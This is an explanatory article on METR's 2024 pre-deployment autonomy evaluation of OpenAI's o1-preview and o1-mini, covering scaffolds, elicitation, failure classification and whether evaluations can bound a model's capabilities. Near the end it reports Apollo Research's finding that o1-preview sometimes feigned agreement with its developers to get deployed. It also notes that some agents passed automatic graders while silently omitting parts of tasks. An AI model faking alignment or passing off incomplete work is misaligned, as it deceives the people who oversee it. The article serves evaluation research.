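# METR's pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI o1-preview and o1-mini (2024)

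## How METR tested AI agents before September 2024

In August and September 2024, the research nonprofit METR tested two new OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, to see whether they could carry out long tasks and AI research on their own. METR found that they did no better than the best publicly available model at the time, but could not determine how capable they might become with more work.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), formerly ARC Evals, tests the most advanced language models, sometimes with the developer's cooperation and sometimes without. In *Evaluation reports*, a dated list of this work, METR says that it accepts no compensation for the evaluations and no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and companies bill by them). METR still depends on the companies for access to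 unreleased models.

METR tests for autonomy. In an example protocol from March of that year, METR (2024) described the concern as systems that can do substantial harm from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck. Three scenarios recur in its work. In self-replication, a model acquires money and computers and keeps copies of itself running. In a cyberattack, it finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's networks. In automated AI research, it speeds up the development of its own successors, which METR thought might be the most worrying scenario. A model doesn't need harmful goals for any of this to happen, because a thief who stole its weights, the numbers that training produces, could instruct it to do the work.

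This leaves out many dangers, such as a model that gives a would-be poisoner good advice or makes convincing deepfakes. In an October 2024 talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Beth Barnes (2024) said that METR does not test for bioweapon design or persuasion, and asked other groups not to assume that "METR's got it covered".

### What an agent does

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. The scaffold is the program that prompts the model, runs its commands and returns the results.

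OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the risks of an earlier model, describes one of the company's own agent tests. The agent gets access to a cloud computing account and has to set up an open-source language model there that other programs can send requests to. The scaffold gives GPT-4o the instructions and a list of tools. GPT-4o writes a command, such as one to create a login key, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. GPT-4o uses that output to write the next command, and the process repeats until it submits its work or runs out of budget. In most attempts at tasks of this kind, GPT-4o completed single steps, such as creating keys and logging in, but then spent a long time debugging simple mistakes by trial and error. A few attempts got further and passed the automatic grader. In one case, OpenAI's staff found only by checking manually that the agent had started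 a web server with the right interface but no language model behind it.

An agent might fail such a task because it submits its answer unchecked, with most of its budget unused. An evaluator can change the scaffold so that it reports the remaining budget and reminds the model to check its work. If the agent then succeeds, the earlier score mostly reflected the scaffold. This kind of work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, scaffolds, more computation or fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples).

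METR also compares an agent's score with a human baseline, the results of skilled people on the same tasks. METR placed a task much like OpenAI's, building a local server that imitates a language model's interface, among those that take a person between 15 minutes and an hour. An agent that still fails this task after many attempts is failing at work that a competent engineer can finish within an hour.

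### Tasks, timed people and a score

METR's autonomy task suite is a set of multi-step problems in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and related skills. METR grades them by how long a person with the right expertise needs. In March 2024 the range looked like this:

| Level | Human working time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick research questions and coding tasks |
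| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problems, simple programs |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repairing a Linux server, reverse-engineering a short program |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Making a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicating a machine-learning paper, building a strong board-game program |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Finding duplicate payments across currencies and time zones |
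| 6 | 64–256 hours | Finding a hole in a network and writing a worm that turns it into a botnet |

METR wrote most of the tasks from scratch so that a model could not have memorised the solutions from the web. METR acknowledges in *Resources* that the suite had few very difficult tasks. The tasks measured a broad ability to do engineering and research at a professional level without help, and were not closely tied to any one threat. A good score was therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but did not show that it could carry out any particular attack.

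To measure how long tasks take people, METR used times from real human attempts where it had them and estimates where it did not. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers METR's later practice, describes the people it hires as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR keeps the tasks self-contained and well specified to be fair to both humans and AI agents. The tasks therefore differ from most real jobs, which rely on background knowledge that a newcomer, human or AI, lacks.

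The agent then attempted the same tasks in virtual environments, with a deliberately simple scaffold. At a minimum, the scaffold had to let the model reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and handle tasks too long for its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). METR published baseline agents of this kind and expected the AI companies to have significantly better ones. It recommended a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. It also recommended repeated runs, because the same agent with the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time.

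A plain success percentage depends on how many easy tasks are in the suite, so the March protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Tasks at level *L* take between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes. The evaluator averages the runs of each task, then the tasks within each level, and adds up the level averages to get *T*. The score in hours is *H* = 4^*T* / 60. In one of METR's illustrations, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4 and zero above that. These add up to 3.34, which gives a score of about 1.7 hours. METR was willing to say that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaning a risk of more than 0.1%. It called this "a very conservative bound" and admitted that human hours are not a great measure of how difficult tasks are for models.

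In its August 2024 research update, METR compared agents with people more directly. It measured the share of tasks an agent completed, then worked out how much time per task people needed to complete the same share. For agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this was about 30 minutes.

That figure is easy to misread. If people with half an hour per task finish, say, a third of the suite, then the agents finished about a third of it too, and not necessarily the same third. An agent can fail a ten-minute task and complete a two-hour one without moving the total. Nor does it make sense to hold the 30 minutes against the one-hour line in the March protocol, since the two numbers come from different sums. (METR later built a more formal measure on the same idea, the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*,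 define as the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time.)

### GPT-4o, and what counts as a failure

The closest precedent for METR's evaluation of o1-preview was its evaluation of GPT-4o, dated 7 August 2024. METR ran a simple agent on 77 tasks in 30 families, or groups of related tasks, and compared its performance with that of people under different time limits. Those counts are from OpenAI's original system card; the October version lists 86 tasks in 31 families. In the October version, OpenAI reports that METR found no significant increase in the abilities tested over GPT-4, its predecessor. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *GPT-4o system card* (2024), a LessWrong forum post, quotes a more detailed ranking from METR's report, which placed GPT-4o slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet but above GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. These findings can both be true if the differences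 between neighbouring models were small relative to the noise.

The evaluation also included a few simple attempts at elicitation and an analysis of why the agent failed. The reasons for failure matter as much as the number of failures, because an agent can score zero if it misunderstands cryptography or if its scaffold cuts off half the instructions, and only the first failure is evidence about the model's abilities. In guidelines published in March, METR (2024) proposed sorting failures by whether they reflect the model's abilities.

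A spurious failure is one that evaluators judge could be fixed by better elicitation. It has little to do with underlying ability, and the same small fix works on almost any task. Spurious failures include all bugs, as well as ethical refusals, waiting for confirmation from a human who isn't there, and doing part of the job and then suggesting that someone else finish it. A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model might reason incorrectly about a difficult technical concept or lose track of its goal halfway through. METR called cases in between "tradeoffs". An agent that runs out of budget because it checks every step too carefully would do better if it hurried, but hurrying would make it fail on another task.

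METR's rule of thumb for telling spurious failures from real ones was that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and that spurious failures recur and err in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks has a habit that can be trained away, but if it underestimates some tasks and overestimates others, it is probably just bad at judging difficulty.

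The evaluator first improves the agent on a set of practice tasks, then runs it on the test tasks and has someone read the transcripts. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator fixes the cause and reruns the task, patches the problem and lets the agent continue, or counts the attempt as a success. Real failures still count as failures, provided the evaluator made an honest effort to fix them on the practice tasks. The final score should come close to what a competent team could get out of the model with moderate effort, without METR having to do all that work itself.

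The results depend on the evaluator's judgement about which failures are fixable. Mistaking a fixable failure for a real one makes the model look weaker than it is, and the opposite mistake makes it look stronger. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them for a full evaluation or tested experimentally whether the categories behave as it expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The method is also slow, because people have to read the transcripts and fix the problems they find, and it works best when the evaluator has the model for long enough to repeat the process several times.

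### Access before o1

For most of the preceding year, METR had no unreleased models to test. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed the public record in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR had no standing arrangements to test models before release, though many people in the field believed it did. It had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. On its homepage, METR described informal pilots and wrote of formal agreements, "We do not yet have such arrangements".

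Other evaluators had little more access. The only recent case Stein-Perlman could find was Google DeepMind, which had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI Safety Institute, but only with the safety training in place and without permission to fine-tune. His entry for OpenAI read "Currently nothing". The companies did use red-teamers, outside experts who probe a model for bad behaviour, but he did not consider them a substitute for evaluation groups. He estimated that a red-teamer spends about ten hours on a model, while an evaluation group uses a test suite that took about 10,000 hours to develop.

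Stein-Perlman wanted evaluators to have deeper access than customers get, including a version of the model without its safety training. If specialists with these advantages fail to elicit a dangerous capability, that is decent evidence that ordinary users will fail too, and much stronger evidence than if the specialists had only the access users have. The companies had reasons to hold back, since sharing models early risks leaks, and Anthropic said that working with METR had taken significant engineering support. According to one commenter, an employee at one of the labs dismissed outside evaluators as "very slow" and worse than the lab's own staff at eliciting capabilities. That may well have been true, but it does not address the case for independent evaluation.

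The GPT-4o evaluation also came after release. METR lists it as a partnership with the developer, but OpenAI states that the work followed the release of the model's text version. More than 100 red-teamers had been trying out snapshots of GPT-4o since early March. Stein-Perlman welcomed the evaluation as "better than nothing" but said that testing before deployment would be much better. Barnes said in October 2024 that in such partnerships METR usually signs a non-disclosure agreement, gets some access, and has no authority to warn people if it finds a problem.

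METR got access to o1-preview and o1-mini before their release, and the models were of a new kind. In the system card for two later o-series models, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it trained the series "with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out to reach an answer. Reinforcement learning makes reasoning that tends to earn a reward in training more common. Users could already ask earlier models to think step by step, but o1 learned in training to reason at length before it answered. Nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how such a model would behave as an agent. Barnes reported that the gain from elicitation varies a lot between models, some of which act sensibly from the start while others need a different format and more work to get good results. METR's plain scaffolds predated o1.

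## The two weeks of testing and what they found

The account below draws on METR's section of the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, which OpenAI (2024) issued with the models on 12 September, and on METR's public thread about the results and its later papers and talks. It does not draw on the full report that METR published on this evaluation.

METR received o1-mini and two successive versions of o1-preview, and stopped testing on 9 September.

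| Model | METR's access began | Days until 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview-early | 26 August | 14 |
| o1-mini | 28 August | 12 |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 6 |

The periods overlap, so METR had to fit its work on all three models into the same fourteen days. The six days with o1-preview included a weekend. Other outside testers had started in early August, about three weeks before METR. OpenAI released both models three days after METR stopped, and noted in the system card that testers were not endorsing its deployment plans by taking part.

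OpenAI's own tests showed large differences between a near-final version of o1-preview and the final one. The near-final version solved 26.7% of a set of high-school hacking exercises when given 12 attempts at each, and the final version solved 43.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have checked for fairness, the score rose from 28.4% to 41.4%. OpenAI did not specify where METR's copy of 3 September fell between these two versions, so the public may have received a somewhat better model than the one METR tested.

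### Results with the baseline scaffold

METR first ran the models in its baseline scaffold, a simple loop. Both o1-mini and o1-preview seemed to struggle. They used the tools poorly and did not respond appropriately to feedback from the environment, such as error messages. o1-preview scored well below GPT-4o.

This was an odd result for a model that had just set records on mathematics and coding benchmarks. It happened partly because OpenAI had not trained either model to use tools for running code or editing files. OpenAI's own staff also had to work around this. For SWE-bench Verified, they chose an open-source scaffold called Agentless and gave each model five tries at producing a patch. For their agent tasks, they wrote a small program that picked Python commands out of the model's answer and ran them.

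Even with that help, the o1 models did well only on the smaller steps of OpenAI's agent tasks. As with GPT-4o, a few attempts at the full tasks passed the automatic grader even though the agent had silently left out major parts. In several runs, it had set up an easier language model instead of the one the task named. OpenAI noted a similar weakness in the hacking exercises, where the models often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly or failed to change strategy when the first one didn't work.

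METR also found real strengths. The two models seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans, and giving advice or suggesting corrections. METR later published an example from a data-analysis task that asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o searched only among buildings completed in that year. o1-preview understood that the building could be older and searched everything completed by then. (By that time METR was running o1-preview in an adapted scaffold, so the example illustrates its reasoning and not its performance in the simple loop.)

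Barnes's guess in October, which fits both parts of the finding, was that o1 mostly tries to do things in one step. It does well on problems of limited length that it can think through from the start, and badly when it has to run an experiment, learn from the result and change its plan. Most of METR's tasks are of the second kind.

Under its own March guidelines, METR could not treat the baseline score as a measure of the model. It had written that a new model should not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic agent skills: following instructions, using the tool format, and making a reasonable attempt at the goal. A model that does worse at these probably needs more elicitation, so METR worked on the scaffold.

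### Two changes to the scaffold

After four days of this work, o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks. The system card describes two changes.

One was to have the o1 models advise other models. If the task were to repair a Linux server, for example, the o1 model might read the record so far and suggest that the web server won't start because another program is using its port. A second model would turn this advice into a command, read the output and continue. The o1 model only has to produce one self-contained piece of reasoning at a time, which it does well, while the other model handles the tools. The score then reflects the combined performance of both models. That is acceptable if the worry is misuse, since anyone with access to both could combine them, but it is a poor guide to how well o1-preview works as an agent by itself.

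The other change was to produce several options at each step and select one to run. This suits a model that often writes a bad command but can recognise a good one. Small improvements at each step add up over a long task, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a task takes 20 steps, that each command has a 70% chance of being sound, and that one bad command ruins the attempt. The chance of success is 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand. If the model instead writes three independent commands at each step and always picks a sound one when there is one, the chance of having a sound command to pick is 1 − 0.3^3, or 97.3%, and the chance of getting through all 20 steps rises to about 58%. The real gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, sometimes picks the wrong option, and can often recover from a bad step.

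METR later used both ideas in a scaffold called Triframe, which it originally developed for o1-preview. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), before every action an advisor thinks about strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold runs only the action with the highest rating. When METR tested the finished o1 in this way, the model wrote one plan, three commands based on the plan, and three more that didn't use it, to add variety. It then gave each of the six commands two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold ran the command with the best average.

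When OpenAI (2024) updated the system card in December, it replaced METR's results for o1-preview with results for an early version of the finished o1. That version chose among six options at each step and performed as well as people who had two hours per task, but neither figure applies to the September tests of o1-preview.

### Whether the comparison was fair

o1-preview tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two models were tested in different set-ups. o1-preview ran in a scaffold that METR had adapted for it, while Claude ran in the baseline scaffold. The adapted agent also used more computation per action, because it wrote several options and discarded most of them.

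METR tried the same adaptations on other models and found smaller, mixed effects, which is the best evidence that the comparison was reasonable. A general improvement would have helped the other models by a similar amount, so the adaptations seem mostly to have fixed a weakness specific to o1-preview. But even a small gain would have put Claude ahead again, and METR had not spent four days looking for the changes that would suit Claude best. Under the March guidelines, evaluators should use the best-performing version of an agent. METR did more to meet that standard for o1-preview than for Claude, though Claude may have needed less adaptation.

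In a later study, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Changing only the scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, so if two models tie in different scaffolds, either one could be clearly ahead when both use the same scaffold.

METR found less of an effect in February 2026, when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. Neither Anthropic's Opus 4.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5 did significantly better in its maker's product. METR's preliminary results did suggest that Opus 4.5 worked better in a simple loop and GPT-5 in Triframe. If the same was true of the companies' 2024 models, METR had happened to give Claude and o1-preview the scaffolds that suited them. But Opus 4.5 and GPT-5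 are much newer models, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

METR wanted to know whether o1-preview could do more as an agent than a model that anyone could already use, so it made sense to give the new model extra help. A test in identical scaffolds would have put o1-preview below GPT-4o and made it look safer than it was. However, the extra help makes the result much weaker as a ranking of the two models. METR did not treat the tie as an upper limit on what o1-preview could do, and said that it could not confidently set one.

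Less is known about o1-mini, because the score below GPT-4o and the published results for choosing among options were both for o1-preview. o1-mini had the same trouble with tools and the same strengths in planning and advice, and agents that used its advice also performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller model was not necessarily weaker. OpenAI described o1-mini as particularly effective at coding, and it scored 35.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.4% for the near-final o1-preview.

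### The AI research tasks

METR also gave the adapted o1-preview agent its seven AI research tasks, later published as RE-Bench. Each takes a skilled person about eight hours. In the October talk, Barnes said METR had chosen problems where the aim is to improve a number, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of a prediction. The tasks resemble the work of companies that build frontier models, but many have a twist so that an agent can't succeed by repeating a standard tutorial. One task is to build a model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentiation. For comparison, METR had by then collected about 44 days of work by human experts on these tasks.

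The agent made non-trivial progress on two of the seven tasks. One was to write a scaffold for GPT-3.5, roughly as METR's staff had just done for o1-preview, so that this much older OpenAI model could solve competitive programming problems in the language Rust. In METR's later description of this task, the score is the percentage solved out of 175 problems that the agent has not seen. The other task was to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions. In the later description, another language model judges the answers from the agent's version against those from the original GPT-2 and from an existing fine-tuned version.

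"Progress" on such a task means a better score, not a finished job. The agent may have done best on these two because someone who knows the usual recipe for prompting or fine-tuning a model can get a decent result from a good first plan. Other tasks in the set, such as writing faster code for a graphics processor, depend more on measuring the result and trying again, which o1-preview was weak at. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only two successes.

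Overall, o1-preview did somewhat worse than the best public model on the research tasks. METR called the comparison imprecise because of speed problems with the API through which its agents sent requests to OpenAI's models. On a task with a time limit, an agent that waits longer for each reply can run fewer experiments. The delay would have especially hurt the adapted agent, which needed several replies for each action. In March, METR had already listed queues and rate limits on time-sensitive tasks among the bugs that produce spurious failures.

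Slow replies may not explain the whole gap. In the October talk, Barnes showed that people's scores on the research tasks kept rising as they got more time, while the models' scores, including o1-preview's, levelled off. Faster replies might therefore not have helped o1-preview much. Barnes expected that fine-tuning on tasks with many steps would help it make better use of the time.

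## Why the results set no upper limit, and how they were received

METR could not confidently set an upper bound on the capabilities of o1-preview or o1-mini. OpenAI included METR's three reasons in the system card: the models reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

Good reasoning matters here because an agent's weakest skill limits its score. A model that works out why a server is down still fails if it writes the repair command in a format that the scaffold can't read. The o1 models' weakest skill was using tools, which OpenAI had not trained them to do. Extra training could plausibly fix that, while poor reasoning would be much harder to fix. However, METR's praise for the models' reasoning was a qualitative judgement and was not based on a score.

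The gains from scaffold work are firmer evidence that the results set no upper limit. In four days, METR's changes to the scaffold raised o1-preview from below GPT-4o to level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another four days might have added much less, because the easiest fixes usually come first. But evaluators have grounds to suspect a ceiling only when scores stop rising despite continued work, and o1-preview's score had just risen quickly.

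METR found that only a small proportion of the o1-preview agents' remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations of the model. Its March guidelines aimed to remove spurious failures until the score came close to what a competent team could achieve with moderate effort. Because so many spurious failures remained, METR probably hadn't reached that point.

METR therefore believed that its results understated what the models could do with more computation or a little fine-tuning. More computation lets an agent consider more options before each action. Fine-tuning on examples of tool use could teach it the format it kept getting wrong. OpenAI similarly wrote that better prompts, more computation or fine-tuning would probably raise both models' scores in its own tests on SWE-bench Verified.

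### What a score can prove

A score belongs to a model, a scaffold and a budget together. Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be a model's score in scaffold *a* with budget *b*. Its capability at a budget of *B* is then the best score that anyone could get from it without spending more than that:

*C*(*B*) = max *S*(*a*, *b*), over every scaffold *a* and every budget *b* ≤ *B*

An evaluator measures *S* for a few scaffolds and budgets. Luck aside, the best result is a lower bound on *C*, and trying another scaffold can only raise this bound or leave it unchanged. If METR had stopped after its simple loop, its lower bound for o1-preview would have been below GPT-4o's score, which would have been correct as a bound but a poor estimate of what the model could do.

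If many skilled people try very different methods and none works, an easy method is less likely to exist. But nobody can try every scaffold, and the strength of this evidence depends on how hard people have tried and how varied their methods were.

With unlimited computing power, a program that tried every possible command would eventually solve many tasks with any model, however weak. A useful upper bound must therefore also specify a budget, for example by estimating what a criminal group could achieve with $100,000 and six months.

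### Whether evaluators could find an upper bound

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, took up this problem in December 2024, after OpenAI released the finished o1. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, he quoted OpenAI's statement that readers should treat its tests as "a lower bound for potential risks". OpenAI concluded that it needed to release models gradually and monitor how people used them. Mowshowitz objected that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound on its risks. He feared that a company could one day release a model without realising it had dangerous abilities, because the modest adjustments that revealed them came only after release.

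Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at METR, replied on LessWrong (as LawrenceC) that this was a classic problem with evaluations. A prompt that gets a model to complete a task is strong evidence that the model can do it, but there are far too many reasonable prompts to try them all and show that it can't. People who argue that a model is incapable usually assume that the evaluators tried as hard as users will after release. Chan thought this was almost certainly untrue, because far more people use a model once it is released.

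As a remedy, Chan proposed giving evaluators an advantage over users, such as a model not trained to refuse requests or permission to do a small amount of fine-tuning. Stein-Perlman had proposed much the same in May. Chan pointed out that OpenAI had given experts models without refusal training in its original biological tests, but said that practical and economic obstacles made such access rare.

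OpenAI's tests of o1-preview show how refusals can hide what a model can do. The version with safety training frequently refused to build a copy of OpenAI's programming interface, which lowered its score on some of the agent subtasks. The effect of safety training is less clear on SWE-bench Verified. The version without the extra safety training solved 38.4% of the problems, ten percentage points more than the near-final version that had it. But the final version, which also had safety training, did better than either, so the training can't fully explain the differences in score.

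OpenAI's own staff had the advantages that Chan described. They tested versions without the extra safety training and used custom training where they thought it relevant. OpenAI lists METR among the outside red-teamers, who worked through an API or a similar interface for sending prompts. OpenAI did not mention any fine-tuning access for METR in the card.

Even fine-tuning can't guarantee an upper bound on a model's abilities. In an earlier comment on a different study, Chan had warned against treating any particular fine-tuning run as one, because small changes in the set-up can change the result a lot. Still, Chan thought it plausible that serious effort on fine-tuning brings out abilities more efficiently than serious effort on prompts. Chan also noted that a company's own staff probably start using a model before the pre-deployment tests begin, so even a good upper bound would come too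 late for risks from that use.

Chan broadly agreed with Mowshowitz that evaluators could underestimate new models in this way, and personally expected substantial gains for o1 in the coming months. They disagreed about how easy the failures would be to fix. METR had estimated that about 70% of the later model's failures were probably spurious, and Mowshowitz expected those caused by an unfamiliar tool format to be "super easy to fix". Chan replied that METR used "spurious" broadly. In experiments with earlier models, only about half of the problems METR classed as spurious could be fixed with little effort.

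The difference is large, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures, or 70%, are spurious. The score rises to 82 if evaluators can fix all of those failures and to 61 if they can fix half. Both figures are probably too high, since an agent that gets past a formatting error may then run into something it can't do.

### OpenAI's low rating for autonomy

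OpenAI published METR's caveats and rated both models low risk for model autonomy. The rating came from its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks that rates each type of risk low, medium, high or critical. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and sets these ratings. OpenAI may release a model only if its rating is medium or below after safety measures are in place. OpenAI rated both o1 models medium overall because of their results on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

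A low rating for autonomy meant that neither model made enough progress in copying itself out of OpenAI's systems, improving itself or acquiring resources to count as a medium risk. OpenAI based this on three kinds of test:

- **Interview questions for research engineers.** Without its extra safety training, o1-preview scored 80.4% on 97 multiple-choice questions, against 59.8% for GPT-4o. OpenAI cautioned that such questions test work of about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year.
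- **SWE-bench Verified.** The results were mixed, since GPT-4o's 33.2% was above the score of the near-final o1-preview and below that of o1-mini.
- **Agent tasks.** The main ones included renting a cloud computer with a powerful graphics processor and building a web service that checks its users through the Bitcoin network. Neither model really completed any of the main tasks, though both did well on simpler steps.

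OpenAI did not explain how much weight it gave METR's findings. It wrote that outside assessments "complement" its own and, in the acknowledgements, that its testers had "informed our risk assessments". But the part of the card that justifies the autonomy rating covers only OpenAI's own tests and does not mention METR. According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group set the ratings after reviewing the company's own Preparedness evaluations. This does not show whether METR's warning that its results set no upper limit affected the decision.

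OpenAI's low rating for autonomy may well have been right. METR did not say that the models were dangerous, and its scores showed no sign of a jump past the best public model. If a model fails the main tasks by a wide margin, moderately better elicitation won't change its rating. But OpenAI did not estimate that margin, and it had written that better elicitation would probably raise the SWE-bench scores. A medium rating for autonomy would not have stopped the release either. METR's uncertainty could have blocked it only if OpenAI had thought that extra elicitation might raise the models' rating to high.

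### Reactions in 2024

When people discussed the release on LessWrong in September, one commenter complained that METR had had "only ~10 days to evaluate". That is about the average for the three models, but METR had only six days with the version closest to the one the public received.

The same commenter worried that METR had underestimated the models and wondered whether measuring the probability that a model gives to a successful sequence of actions would have shown more than counting successes. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a task and another has a one-in-a-million chance. In ten attempts, both will very probably score zero, although the first is much closer to succeeding and would gain far more from repeated tries. Measuring the probability would show progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. However, a task can have many solutions, and the probability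 of one may be a poor guide to the chance of finding any.

Another commenter asked why testing should take longer than ten days if METR only had to run the model in its existing framework. The reply was that METR tries to notice and work around spurious failures, and that ten days had apparently not been enough. A framework built for earlier models can run on a new one within hours and still give a misleading score, as METR's simple loop did with o1-preview.

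This led to a more serious worry. Evaluations are supposed to provide a warning when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, but if evaluators need weeks to learn how to test each new kind of model, the warning may come too late. One commenter saw this as the reason for proposals that governments require a long enough testing period and give officials access to the results and the power to stop a release.

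A required testing period would have helped METR with o1-preview, because the model's scores were rising quickly and METR had only days to work. It would not have fully solved the problem, because people keep developing scaffolds after a model is released. Chan said in December that scaffolds such as AIDE had substantially improved o1-preview's coding since its release, though METR had seen no "groundbreaking advancements" from better scaffolding.

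Mowshowitz had also reviewed the September system card. He said six days with the full o1-preview was not much time, and called for outside evaluation with a reasonable review period to become standard practice. He found METR's results disappointing or reassuring, depending on one's point of view, and expected the scores to improve once people learned how to prompt the model. He praised OpenAI for taking the spirit of its framework seriously, citing its willingness to rate the models medium on weapons risks even after adding safety measures.

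Mowshowitz was more worried about models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, and someone may find a way to give it new abilities years later. He thought o1 might be an example, if OpenAI had made it by giving GPT-4o some cheap extra training, because people with the weights of a similar model could do the same once they learned the method. He didn't know how much the training had cost. The argument holds either way, because an upper bound for a downloadable model has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, while a company that keeps the weights can test again and restrict access.

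Much of the argument under his review, like the coverage in several media outlets, was about results from another group, Apollo Research, which studies the risk that AI systems will deceive the people overseeing them. Apollo had given o1-preview a goal to achieve at all costs. The model then found a file showing that its fictional developers wanted something else, and in some runs it pretended to share their aims so that they would deploy it. In Futurism's *OpenAI's Strawberry "Thought Process" Sometimes Shows It Scheming to Trick Users*, Victor Tangermann warned that the model's reasoning might make it an exceptionally good liar. DailyAI's *o1 is smarter but more deceptive with a "medium" danger level* (2024) also put deception in its headline. In the podcast episode *Red Teaming o1 Part 2/2*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution interviewed testers from Apollo and from Haize Labs, another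 of OpenAI's red-teaming organisations.

Apollo's result was easier to report than METR's because Apollo had caught the model doing something, and a single example proves that a model can do it. METR had seen no improvement over public models and could not say how much that meant. Apollo had the same difficulty establishing what o1-preview could not do. Its staff believed the model was incapable of scheming that led to catastrophe, but added that current tests could not definitively rule it out.

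## What later tests showed about o1-preview and about outside testing

METR expected more computation or a little fine-tuning to raise the o1 models' scores. Later results support this only in part. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, METR's March 2025 comparison of several models on 76 tasks, ranks o1-preview well ahead of GPT-4o, which had beaten it in METR's simple loop. o1-preview's score in that loop was therefore much too low. But it also ranks well behind a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in late October 2024, about six weeks after o1-preview.

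The comparison doesn't test the effect of fine-tuning, because METR adapted o1-preview's scaffold but did not fine-tune the model. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview, so outsiders can no longer find out how extra training in tool use would have affected it.

An early version of the finished o1, not o1-preview, matched people who had two hours per task. METR reported in January 2025 that this model scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the baseline scaffold. o1-preview's own gain, in September, only brought it level with Claude. Still, the baseline scaffold hid much of what a second model in the series could do, so the trouble in September was probably not specific to o1-preview.

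A later analysis of o1's failures also fits METR's view that many were fixable. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in 32 o1 runs and 31 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two. o1's most common fault was giving up too early, which caused 16 of its failures. That looks like something better elicitation could change, while o1's 13 failures from poor planning or faulty reasoning look more like limits of the model.

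### More attempts at the research tasks

In November 2024 METR published its seven AI research tasks as RE-Bench. For the human baseline, 61 people with professional machine-learning experience made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR recruited them from graduate students, its own job applicants and its staff's professional networks. It asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could by the end of the eight hours. METR later acknowledged that aiming for both may have lowered both scores.

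METR estimated the experts' 16-hour result by taking the best of two experts' eight-hour attempts, and their 32-hour result by taking the best of four. It estimated results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in much the same way. The model's one-hour result was the better of two half-hour attempts, and its 16-hour result was the best of 32.

Starting again helps an agent that gets stuck. In the October talk, Barnes had shown that models' scores levelled off while people's kept rising. If a half-hour attempt has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, 32 independent attempts have a 97% chance of finding at least one. But taking the best of many attempts also makes luck matter more. METR left one of the seven tasks out of the R1 test for this reason, because models often did well on it by happening to pick good numbers.

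o1-preview's progress on two of the seven tasks therefore depended partly on how METR spent the agent's time. METR expected agents to do considerably better with a larger total budget spread over several attempts. Claude would gain from extra attempts too, so this is a better reason for refusing to set an upper bound than for changing the order of the two models.

### A downloadable model of about the same ability

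DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. On the general tasks, METR found that R1 did slightly better than o1-preview and had an even chance of completing tasks that take people about 35 minutes, which puts o1-preview a little below that. R1 was much weaker at AI research, where it needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one hour.

R1 had some of o1-preview's weaknesses as an agent. It had no built-in way to call tools, sometimes invented the output of commands it had not run, and was bad at recovering from its mistakes. Less than a week of work on the scaffold improved its results noticeably, and METR thought basic training as an agent might improve them significantly more.

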